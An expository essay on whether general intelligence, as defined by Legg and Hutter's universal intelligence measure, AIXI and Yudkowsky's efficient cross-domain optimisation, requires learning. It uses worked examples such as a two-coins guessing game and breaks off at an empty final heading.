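# General Intelligence as Performance Across Environments, and Whether It Requires Learning

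## Agents, environments and three meanings of learning

General intelligence is the ability to do well in many kinds of situations. A program that can only play chess lacks it, however well it plays, while a person who can cook, argue, find the way home and pick up a new card game has a good deal of it. Psychologists have tried for about a century to turn this rough idea into a definition, and computer scientists later joined them. Some define intelligence by how well a person or machine does and in how many situations, and others by how readily it learns new abilities.

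A definition of intelligence as success in many environments already requires learning if nothing could succeed so widely without it. If something could, anyone who thinks learning is essential to intelligence has to add it to the definition.

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) gave a well-known definition of intelligence as a measure of an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition does not mention learning, but they distilled it from ten psychologists' definitions, six of which mention learning or adapting, and they regard learning as implicit in their own. They argue that an agent that could not learn from experience would do worse in so many environments that the definition does not need to list learning separately. Whether they are right depends on what counts as an environment and, even more, on what counts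 as learning.

### The Two Coins Game

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it interacts with, including the rule that decides its rewards. Legg and Hutter explain the terms with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses before the coins settle whether zero, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise.

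The player is the agent, and the coins, the toss and the payout are the environment. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0. Legg and Hutter use reward to set the goal because it works even for agents that don't understand language, much as a trainer uses treats with a dog.

The history is the record of all observations, rewards and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for each possible history. In symbols, $\pi(a_k \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 \dots o_k r_k)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a_k$ in round $k$, given the history up to then.

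With two fair coins, one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. The best policy is to guess one head every round, regardless of the history. This earns 50 cents a round on average, and a player who knows that the coins are fair has nothing to learn.

If the coins are biased so that each lands heads with probability $p$, two heads come up with probability $p^2$ and exactly one with probability $2p(1-p)$, so two becomes the better guess once $p$ exceeds two thirds. At $p = 0.9$, guessing one earns an average of 18 cents a round and guessing two earns 81. Now suppose the coins are equally likely to be fair or biased with $p = 0.9$, and the player does not know in advance which they are. Always guessing one earns an average of 34 cents a round, and always guessing two earns 53. A player who watches for a while and then settles on the better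 guess approaches an average of 65.5 cents. Legg and Hutter expect an intelligent agent to realise after a number of rounds that the coins are probably biased, and to change its strategy.

A player can change guesses without changing policy, though. For example, one policy is to guess one for twenty rounds and, after that, to guess two if more than two thirds of the coins so far have landed heads, none if fewer than one third have, and one otherwise. The whole rule is set before the first toss and stays the same, while the guesses change because the history does. Does a player who follows it learn anything?

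### Three things people call learning

There is no agreed answer to whether success across environments requires learning, because researchers define learning differently. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a list of more than fifty definitions from psychology, neuroscience, ecology and computer science. They see a basic divide between "functional" definitions, in which learning produces a change in behaviour, and "structural" ones, in which it produces a change inside the system. Both kinds matter for this question, as does a third, more demanding meaning that concerns where a skill comes from.

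*Adaptive behaviour* is learning in the functional sense, where an agent's actions depend on past experience in a way that raises reward. A driver shows it by slowing down for a bend after the car slid on the previous one, and the coin player shows it by switching to guessing two. An observer can establish it by watching the agent's behaviour alone.

*Lasting change* is learning in the structural sense, in which experience alters something the agent stores and uses later. For example, someone who burns a hand on a metal pan handle reaches for a cloth the following week.

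Adaptive behaviour can occur without lasting change. Suppose a coin player with no memory reads a score sheet on the table before each guess and applies the rule above. Her guesses adapt to the bias, but nothing in her has changed, and if someone takes the sheet away she goes back to guessing one. This conclusion depends on treating the sheet as separate from the player. A person can also change without behaving differently, for example by storing a fact and never acting on it, which Lövdén and colleagues call the problem of "behavioral silence". They propose that a system learns when processing information from its environment changes its properties in a way that alters what it could do and how it would react to that information again. The player with the score sheet does not learn under this definition.

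*Learning an unprepared task* means gaining a skill that neither the agent nor its designers had in advance. For example, a retired bookkeeper who has never seen a spreadsheet might work out how to keep a club's accounts in one. For people, the "designer" is evolution, which did not give them the skill of using spreadsheets.

The coin player adapts its behaviour without this ability. The rule's author had already worked out that the coins might be biased, how to detect the bias and what to do in each case. The player got only the missing number from experience. Suppose the organiser now uses fair coins but changes the payout, so that the winning guess is always the number of heads in the previous round. The player would keep guessing "one" and win about half the time. A person would probably spot the pattern and then win every round.

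Lasting change can also depend heavily on preparation. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, describe "prepared learning" in animals. Rats easily connect a stomach illness with something they tasted, even hours earlier, but not with a light they saw or a sound they heard. The rat learns, since it did not know beforehand which taste to avoid, but evolution had already narrowed the search because in nature taste is a far better clue to the cause of an illness than light or sound. Selection can shift such preferences fairly fast. Lotem and Halpern cite an experiment in which fruit flies grew more sensitive to whichever cue researchers had kept reliable over 40 generations. "Unprepared" is therefore a matter of degree, and judging how much an agent has learned requires knowing what it started with.

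### Evolution or design, training, and use

Evolution or engineers can build an ability into an agent, training can produce it, or the agent can gain it in use, while performing its tasks. In animals, training and use overlap for most of life. In most current AI models, they are separate periods. Engineers design a network, adjust its parameters (the stored numbers that determine its responses) during training, and then release it with the parameters fixed.

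In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) sort ways of choosing actions by when the agent's problem is solved. For a spinal reflex, the solution is there from the start. In motor adaptation, such as correcting a reach when something keeps pushing the arm aside, the body estimates a few quantities during use, within a scheme it already had. This is the coin player's situation. Habits hold the results of earlier training. An agent plans a detour on the spot, and this need not involve learning, because an agent that already knows how its environment works can calculate what to do.

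Dupoux and colleagues hold that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed, because human experts do the learning for them by collecting data and building a new model. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) is more generous, and describes three stages at which a large model's abilities can develop: continued pre-training on new text, post-training (on instructions, human preferences or rewards), and adaptation after deployment. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the adaptation after deployment is mostly quick adjustment to incoming inputs, often with little stored state or only light updates to the parameters. Such adaptation makes at most a modest lasting change to the model, whereas Dupoux and colleagues find that current models lack a system that keeps teaching itself.

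Legg and Hutter's framework does not distinguish between these periods. The history starts with the agent's first observation, and the policy already includes the results of any evolution, engineering or training before then. The history therefore doesn't show whether the policy took years of learning to produce or somebody wrote it down.

### An old disagreement among psychologists

The division between defining intelligence by success and defining it by learning is older than computers. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium on what intelligence is and how to measure it. According to *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence*, W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence there as the ability to learn, and H. Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter quote a different kind of definition from David Wechsler, whose tests later became the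 standard ones. He defined intelligence as the ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. A person could meet that definition with abilities acquired long ago.

In the symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, S. S. Colvin equated intelligence with the capacity to learn. He thought "mental adaptability to environment" was nearly right but too broad, because it includes instinct. Ants, bees and wasps fit their surroundings very well but seem to learn almost nothing. He was content to call animals intelligent even if they learn only by trial and error.

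A century later Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, makes much the same objection to defining intelligence as adaptation to environments, and he counts Legg and Hutter's definition as one of this kind. Migrating birds adapt successfully, but partly by instinct. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, survive freezing and high pressure, but hardly anyone considers them intelligent. An obvious reply is that intelligence requires success in a wide range of environments. Chen answers that some viruses infect several host species, but this is weak, since a few hosts are a very narrow range compared with the one Legg and Hutter have in mind. The reply still doesn't resolve Colvin's worry. The wasp and the virus would score badly because their abilities are narrow, not because they fail to learn, so a creature with enough instincts, if one were possible, would score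 well.

*Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* offers a way to reconcile the competing views by treating adaptation as the purpose of intelligence, and learning and reasoning as means to it. On this view, general intelligence requires learning only if an agent cannot adapt to a wide range of environments without it.

### Static and dynamic tests

The same disagreement affects how intelligence is measured. Colvin pointed out that vocabulary and arithmetic tests measure what people have already learned, and the tester has to infer from this how well they learn. The inference is sound only if everyone tested had a similar opportunity to learn the material.

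Legg and Hutter call a test static if it scores what a person knows and can solve now. Most standard intelligence tests are static, including Raven's matrices, in which people identify the missing shape in a pattern, a task that requires hardly any knowledge. In a dynamic test, the tester sets a problem, gives feedback on the answer and sets another, and the score reflects how well the person improves. Someone who learns fast but had little schooling can do badly on a static test and well on a dynamic one. Dynamic tests cost more to run, and the tester can influence the result more easily. Legg and Hutter expect both problems to be smaller for machines, because a program can act as the tester. They also want both the definition and the test of intelligence to account directly for the ability to learn and adapt over time.

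*Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions* (Büchli, Beckmann and Troche, 2026) reports a study of dynamic testing in which 279 Swiss schoolchildren were given 16 puzzles made of shapes that turn or move by hidden rules. One group worked without feedback. In the other two groups, a wrong answer led to practice puzzles with up to four levels of help, from a prompt to try again up to the full solution. A computer gave the help in one group and a trained instructor gave it in the other. The score counted the steps a child took, so it could distinguish two children who would tie on a static test but needed different amounts of help.

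Two weeks later every child took the static version. Both groups that had received feedback beat the group that had not, and the instructor's pupils improved most. Since the benefit lasted two weeks, the feedback must have produced lasting change as well as better answers on the day. It is less clear that the test identifies which children learn best. Its scores predicted school grades no better than the static scores did, and many children ran out of time, with only 36 per cent reaching the hardest puzzles.

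### Is a child as intelligent as an adult?

Legg and Hutter compare a young child with an adult to show how the two views differ. The child adapts quickly to new situations but makes mistakes, in reasoning and action, that the adult knows to avoid. The child may be more intelligent by Woodrow's standard, but the adult clearly is if we judge by present performance. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing children with others of their own age, but a machine has no age group.

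For Legg and Hutter, the disagreement is about whether an agent must manage a task at once, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. They compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. The other explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36. The explorer draws level at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much weight early reward is given relative to late reward.

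They themselves lean towards treating intelligence as the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. Immediate success at a hard task shows experience rather than intelligence, they write, and success in the very long run may take little intelligence, because blindly trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. In an earlier report, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they had already accepted that an intelligent agent may not be the best in any particular environment, especially before it has had time to learn.

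Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), by contrast, treat Legg and Hutter's definition as one based on ability. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* divides definitions of general AI into those based on whether a system can learn to do tasks and those based on whether it can do them without learning them first, and it faults Legg and Hutter for putting ability before adaptability. Both readings have some support. Legg and Hutter mention quick learning when they argue for their definition, but the formula they finally give has no separate term for it. The formula adds up expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. A child's quick learning can therefore raise the total only through the rewards it eventually brings, and an adult who already knows what to do collects rewards that the child misses while learning.

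## Intelligence as performance across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter's informal definition contains an agent, its goals and a wide range of environments. To turn it into a number, they had to decide what counts as achieving a goal, which environments to include and how to combine the results. They made each choice as general as they could, because they wanted a measure that would apply equally to a fly, a person and a program that nobody has written yet. The result is

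$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu)$$

$\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the measure called universal intelligence, $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments considered. $V(\pi,\mu)$ is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and $K(\mu)$ measures the environment's complexity. An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments in $E$, each multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the environment gets more complex.

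### Expected reward and its timing

$V$ is an average, because the agent and the environment may both behave randomly. It is also a total over an unlimited number of rounds, so an agent that earns 0.9 in every round and one that earns 0.1 both end up with infinite reward. Researchers usually solve this by discounting, or counting later rewards for less. If each round of delay cuts a reward's value by 5 per cent, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 when it is 10 rounds away and about 0.004 when it is 100 rounds away. An agent that discounts at this rate looks about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter reject discounting for a universal measure because, whatever the rate, some task needs a longer view. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

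Instead, they include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment determines how soon the agent must succeed. One might offer a half in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on. An agent that misses the first ten rewards there has lost all but about a thousandth of the total. Another might give no reward for a thousand rounds and then give a reward of 1 if the agent has worked out a password. Because the set includes every computable environment that keeps to the limit, Legg (2008) concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that it in effect represents every possible preference between early and late reward. Some environments favour the quick agent in the earlier example, others favour the patient explorer, and both kinds count towards the score.

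Legg and Hutter cap the total reward an environment can give. This may seem unrealistic because the universe has no such rule, but they reply that the universe has no rewards either. In their view, reward is an interpretation of what happens, like the pain people feel when they touch something hot. They think a more accurate model would put a separate goal system between the agent and the world, and the cap would belong to that system. For simplicity, they make the goal system part of the environment. They don't let the agent control it, because a perfect agent would then just give itself the maximum reward.

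### Environments that a computer could simulate

If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, would be useless until people reworked it. Legg and Hutter regard this flexibility as a defining characteristic of intelligence, and they want their measure to capture it by including the largest reasonable set of environments.

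Most conceivable environments have no finite description, so no computer could run them as a test, and most have so little structure that an agent would find nothing to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore keep only the computable ones, in which a program could calculate the probability of each possible observation and reward from the history so far. A computable environment can still be random, like a series of fair coin tosses, because the program only has to calculate that heads has a probability of one half, not predict each toss.

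They see no evidence that the physical world falls outside the set of computable environments, and point out that quantum theory and chaotic systems are computable in principle, though often very hard to compute. The set also covers more than the settings that machine learning researchers usually study. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written with Legg and Hutter, that the set includes environments whose behaviour keeps changing and tasks in which agents have to cooperate.

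### Why simpler environments weigh more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on what an intelligent agent should believe when several explanations fit its observations. Suppose people taking an intelligence test have to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces these four numbers, and it gives 58 as the fifth. People prefer 10 because they apply Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best, and they get credit for that answer. Legg and Hutter argue that a measure of intelligence should likewise reward agents for favouring simple explanations, which it will do on average if simpler environments have more weight.

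The words "on average" matter because adding up results over many environments keeps luck from dominating the score. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one by one and asks "Yes or No?" Each "Yes" wins the note and each "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note a sensible player says "Yes" every time, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still call "Yes" the intelligent answer, since it was the best choice given what the player knew.

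The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it in a loop, while a long string of random digits has high complexity because normally no program much shorter than the string can produce it. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that runs the environment $\mu$. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one thousandth and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.

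Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment could have complicated rules but give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It would be very easy, but it would still get a small weight because it is complex. Legg and Hutter accept this because Occam's razor concerns how complicated the world is, and the agent can't tell in advance which complications will affect its reward.

The weighting is the most disputed part of the formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend partly on the programming language used to measure program length, a problem for which Legg and Hutter admit they have no elegant solution. They allow other weights for other purposes. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) suggests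 making a test reflect knowledge of the world by measuring how long a program must be when it can draw on background knowledge such as Wikipedia.

### One environment, chosen at random

In their 2006 report, Legg and Hutter rewrite the sum in a way that makes the role of learning easier to see. The sum, $\Upsilon$, equals the agent's expected reward in a single environment that mixes all the others. In this mixture, an environment is drawn at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and the agent is put into it without being told which one it is. The weights add up to less than 1, so in the remaining cases the agent gets no reward.

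The Two Coins Game with coins of unknown bias was a small lottery of this kind, with two equally weighted environments. A player who made the same guess every round scored lower on average than one who watched the coins before settling on a guess. The second player scored nearly as well as someone who knew from the start which coins were in use, falling short only because of the rounds spent finding out. When the lottery includes all computable environments, there is far more to find out, and an agent that behaves the same way everywhere misses out on far more reward.

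Legg and Hutter trace this uncertainty to the definitions they started from. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), they argued that the common emphasis on learning and adaptation implies an environment that the agent does not fully know, and they repeat the point in later papers. Rewards add to the uncertainty, because nobody tells the agent its goal and it has to discover from the rewards what to do.

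### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check that the formula ranks agents sensibly by applying it to a series of increasingly capable ones. The first agent acts at random and gets a low score. Only an agent that tried to fail would score lower, but the random agent's score is still above zero because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, give a version of the measure without this free reward. They allow punishments as well as rewards, on a scale from −1 to 1, and pair each environment with a mirror image in which the sign of every reward and punishment is reversed. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way in both, so its scores in the two environments cancel out. If the environments in each pair have equal weight, the agent's total score is zero.

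The coin player who counts heads and ignores the winnings is an agent of this kind. In the mirror game, where a right guess costs a dollar, that player would keep guessing right and losing money. To score above zero under these conditions, an agent must let past rewards affect its actions. This is the best formal support for the claim that the measure already requires learning, but it shows only that the agent must adapt its behaviour, which it could do by following a rule that someone wrote in advance. The proof also needs the symmetrical weights, which Alexander and Hutter obtain by modifying the programming language used to measure complexity.

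The next agent in the series, Deep Blue, has expertise that the random agent lacks. It earns nearly all the available reward at chess, but this hardly affects its overall score. If the shortest program for chess took 100 bits, perfect play would add less than 10⁻²⁷ to the total. An agent that gained one hundredth of the available reward in a single 20-bit environment would add about 10⁻⁸. Deep Blue misses such gains because it cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

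One agent learns by keeping a table that records, for each observation, how much reward followed each action. When an observation comes up again, the agent takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random, which lets it discover options it would never have tried. This agent shows both adaptive behaviour and lasting change, since it keeps the table. It can pick up skills that its designer never thought of, provided they are simple enough to fit the table. Legg and Hutter conclude that it beats the random agent in almost all environments and has a higher total score than Deep Blue. The comparison with Deep Blue does not isolate the value of learning, because Deep Blue is narrow as well as unable to learn.

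The table-keeper fails at some very simple tasks. Suppose an agent can go "up" or "down", observes nothing but its reward, and is rewarded whenever its action differs from the one before. The best strategy is to alternate, but the table-keeper only tracks how well "up" and "down" have each done overall, so it cannot connect an action with the one before it. Legg and Hutter therefore introduce an agent whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards. This agent can discover that "up" is rewarded after "down" and "down" after "up". It learns in the same way as the table-keeper, but its memory lets it learn more patterns.

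The longer memory needs a bigger table, which takes longer to fill. Legg and Hutter overlook this delay when they infer that the longer memory raises the score in general. They reason that the new agent can adapt to every pattern that the old one could. But in the alternating environment the available reward halves every round, so an agent that misses the first six rewards has lost more than 98 per cent of the total. An agent with a built-in habit of alternating would collect everything without learning anything. When rewards shrink this quickly, good preparation can raise the score more than the ability to learn.

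Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to illustrate planning. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round for a larger reward. In the first two rounds, resting twice earns 3/64 in total, while climbing and then sliding earns 16/64. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, apart from the occasional random climb. Legg and Hutter's next agent adds its estimates of the next two rewards, so it climbs. It learns no better than its predecessor but makes better use of what it has learned. It also needs its predecessor's memory, because its observations don't show whether it is at the top or the bottom.

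It is usually hard to prove which of two more elaborate agents has the higher score. Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would rank. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter suggest that some learning algorithms might not score far below people.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, ranks highest on this measure. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and gives simpler environments higher probability, using the same weights as the formula. After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, raising those of the environments that made the result likely and lowering the rest. To choose an action, it considers every possible future, calculates how likely each is under its current beliefs,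 and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore because, as Genewein and colleagues explain, it tries things out when it expects the information to bring more reward later, and stops once it is sufficiently certain.

No agent has a higher $\Upsilon$ than AIXI, partly because Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI. An argument for $\Upsilon$ that relied only on this derivation would be circular. Legg recognises in his thesis that someone would still need to show that a measure built around AIXI measures intelligence, so he and Hutter began with the psychologists' definitions and worked towards the formula from there.

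### What kind of learner AIXI is

AIXI combines learning, memory and planning, but its policy, like the coin player's rule, never changes. Only its history and the beliefs it bases on that history change. Its learning is therefore the most powerful kind of adaptive behaviour. Whether AIXI also undergoes lasting change depends on whether its record of the past counts as part of the agent.

Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as a learning algorithm, so they would compare it with a language model's architecture and training method together, and score both over their whole lifetimes. A fair comparison with the trained model would require giving AIXI the same training data first, because the model has already learned from an enormous amount of experience and AIXI begins with none. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a particular set of tests, since AIXI has the best average across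 environments but is not necessarily the best in every one. AIXI would eventually overtake the specialised system as the tests became broader.

Learning also has limits that no agent can overcome. One environment in Legg's thesis puts the agent in either heaven or hell after the first round and keeps it there forever, whatever it does next. In several familiar kinds of problem, including choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown odds, sorting items into classes and playing the same game again and again, mistakes are never permanent or don't affect later rounds. Legg shows that an agent designed like AIXI for one of these kinds of problem will eventually learn to act optimally. The result doesn't establish how long this takes. Guarantees that AIXI will learn quickly are impossible in some settings and were still unproved in others when Legg wrote.

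### Why the definition lists no abilities

Many psychologists would explicitly include learning in the definition. A statement signed by 52 experts describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter see no conflict with their own definition. They regard all of these abilities as "implicit" in it, and intelligence as their "effect". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a survey of some seventy definitions, adds the ability to understand to the list.

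This argument shows that learning contributes to intelligence. An agent that lost the ability to learn would score lower, other things being equal. It does not follow that every high-scoring agent must learn, because some other ability might make up for the loss. Legg and Hutter think intelligence could result from many other capacities, including some that humans lack.

The formula does reward fast learning, though. In any environment that gives rewards throughout, an agent that finds the right action after 5 rounds collects more than one that takes 50. Legg and Hutter call an agent that learns very quickly "data efficient", and say that universal intelligence tests for this, though it doesn't account for how much computing power the agent uses. In 2006 they called their measure a highly dynamic test, because the agent has to deal with an environment that keeps responding to it. They contrast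 this with tests in which the agent only predicts how a sequence continues, and write that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

Legg and Hutter's main reason for not adding learning to the definition is that nobody knows which abilities a complete list should contain. The abilities needed depend on the tasks, and a list based on human abilities might exclude a machine that succeeds in an unfamiliar way. Many of the candidates are also as hard to define as intelligence itself. For example, the psychologist L. M. Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, but abstract thinking then needs a definition too. V. A. C. Henmon's definition included "knowledge possessed", and Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent. They count knowledge only if the agent can use it for something.

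Legg and Hutter's formula already captures understanding, creativity and consciousness to the extent that they measurably affect performance in some well-defined environment. Legg and Hutter do not deny that qualities without such an effect exist, but consider them irrelevant to their goal of building powerful and flexible machines. Some researchers disagree and want to examine a system's architecture before calling it intelligent. Legg and Hutter would accept even a gigantic lookup table of ready-made answers if it performed well enough. They argue that an agent with a very high score would be extremely useful, whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

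### A score that nobody can calculate

No computer can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. Computing the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment requires finding the shortest program that produces it. Some shorter candidates may run forever, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. AIXI is incomputable for the same reason. Even if the complexities were known, working through every possible future would take far too long.

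Legg and Hutter defend the formula by comparing it with the mathematical definition of randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it contains no significant regularity of any kind, and nobody can check for every kind. Statisticians test for many regularities and accept that they may miss one. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Defining intelligence by a fixed set of tests would have the same problem, since a program could consist only of separate routines for the standard kinds of IQ question and be almost useless at anything else. Legg and Hutter think it better to define intelligence as cleanly as possible and then look for good approximations.

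Almost two decades later, Genewein and colleagues use the measure to explain what they mean by human-level and superhuman AI, but not to score any actual system. They describe algorithms that approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. The simplest versions would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to gain intelligence steadily.

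## Intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains

Legg and Hutter's measure does not account for how much computing power an agent uses. In two blog posts, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a definition that does. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means using few resources to steer the future towards preferred outcomes in many domains. A domain is a subject area or kind of situation, such as chess or bridge building, and is less precisely defined than an environment.

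### Counting bits of optimisation

The first post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, explains how to measure steering. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the agent's preferences. Then find what share of them are at least as good as the outcome the agent achieved. The negative base-2 logarithm of that share is the optimisation power in bits:

$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}\right)$$

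Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes. Only one is as good as the best, so achieving it takes $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits of optimisation. Two are at least as good as the second best, so achieving that takes 2 bits. All eight are at least as good as the worst, so an agent that ends up there has shown 0 bits. Each extra bit halves the proportion of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

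Outcomes are rarely equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, therefore replaces the share of outcomes with the probability of getting an outcome at least this good by default, for example if the agent had done nothing. Two bits then means that this probability was one in four.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because real targets can be extremely small. Twenty bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. In an earlier post, *Optimization*, Yudkowsky uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no other arrangement of those atoms would be a vehicle, and rearranging just the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always make the car worse.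 The Corolla is highly optimised but not optimal, since a tiny fraction of the arrangements would be faster or safer cars. Nobody could count all these arrangements, and Yudkowsky offers the measure as an ideal to approximate.

The measure also depends on knowing what the agent prefers. Thirty coin tosses can produce about a billion sequences, so a mind that had wanted the sequence that came up would have shown 30 bits of optimisation power. To avoid finding such minds everywhere, Yudkowsky infers an agent's preferences from some of the evidence and tests them by predicting the rest. Deep Blue passes this test easily, because an observer who knows that it prefers to win can predict the result of a game far better than they can predict any of the moves.

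The calculation doesn't depend on how the agent achieved the outcome. In one version of the Two Coins Game, the winning guess is always the number of heads in the previous round. Someone who guesses at random wins a third of the time, and has about one chance in 59,000 of winning ten rounds in a row. A player who wins all ten has shown nearly 16 bits of optimisation, whether she worked out the pattern herself or a friend told her about it beforehand.

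### Bees, beavers and Deep Blue

A reader of the first post asked how optimisation power differs from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in a single domain. Deep Blue had enough optimisation power to beat Kasparov, but only on a chessboard. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength.

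An agent with broader intelligence can defeat a formidable but narrower opponent. A tiger can chase a person who runs and wait below one who climbs a tree, but a person can defeat it with poisoned meat. Yudkowsky says that the meat was outside the domain the tiger "was designed to learn about". He therefore accepts that the tiger learns, but thinks its learning covers too little. Similarly, Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue by kicking the computer off the table, had the rules allowed it. This takes far less optimisation than winning at chess, but Deep Blue could not have foreseen or prevented it.

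Yudkowsky does not require intelligence to succeed everywhere, since no mind could do well in a universe without order. Even in this universe, people are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs. He describes the human domain as "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes", which roughly means the simpler processes of an orderly world.

Learning enters his account when he writes that people "learn whole new domains by observation", in the way that a beaver might learn to chew a different kind of wood. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on how quickly AI might improve itself, Yudkowsky (2013) repeats the comparison with Deep Blue and says that humans can work in many domains and "learn new fields". In both places he mentions learning when describing people but leaves it out of the definition.

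### Evolution's slow search

Natural selection also optimises across domains. It produced both the bee and the beaver, and it can act on anything that affects how many offspring an organism leaves, including chemistry, flight and social behaviour. A definition that required only optimisation and breadth would count it as highly intelligent. Yudkowsky excludes it by also requiring efficiency. Natural selection is inefficient because a design can be tested only through the lives and deaths of actual organisms.

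An essay he wrote in 2007, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, shows how slow this is. Suppose a new gene gives its bearers 3 per cent more children than average, a large advantage for a mutation. The chance that it spreads at all is about twice the advantage, or 6 per cent. If it does spread, the number of generations it needs to reach everyone is

$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

where $N$ is the size of the population and $s$ is the advantage. For a population of 100,000, this comes to 768 generations, or about 19,000 years at 25 years a generation.

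Evolution takes even longer to produce designs with several interdependent parts. Suppose a second gene gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to organisms that also have the first. When only one organism in a hundred has the first gene, the second gives an average advantage of 0.05 per cent, so its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. It usually spreads only after the first gene has become common. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

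Yudkowsky therefore suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used, though he soon conceded that this only roughly accounts for them. Evolution does very badly by that standard, yet it is arguably a kind of learner, since the results of past trials make lasting changes to the gene pool. So for Yudkowsky, learning from experience is not enough to make a process intelligent, even one that works across many domains.

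People are more efficient partly because they can learn from a single test case and think about whole classes of solutions without trying each one. In 2013 Yudkowsky called people's ability to abstract in this way "a hypothesis about human intelligence, not part of my definition". The same seems true of fast learning. It helps explain how people optimise efficiently, but something that did so by other means would still meet the definition.

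Yudkowsky argues that producing efficient human minds does not make evolution itself efficient. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers were not superhuman chess players, and its skill at chess has to be judged separately from their skill at programming. If the work of preparing an agent is attributed to its makers, the agent is no less efficient because that work took a long time and many resources. An agent with built-in skills for many domains could then qualify as highly intelligent without learning anything more, provided it used few resources when applying those skills.

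### AlphaGo and the phone call

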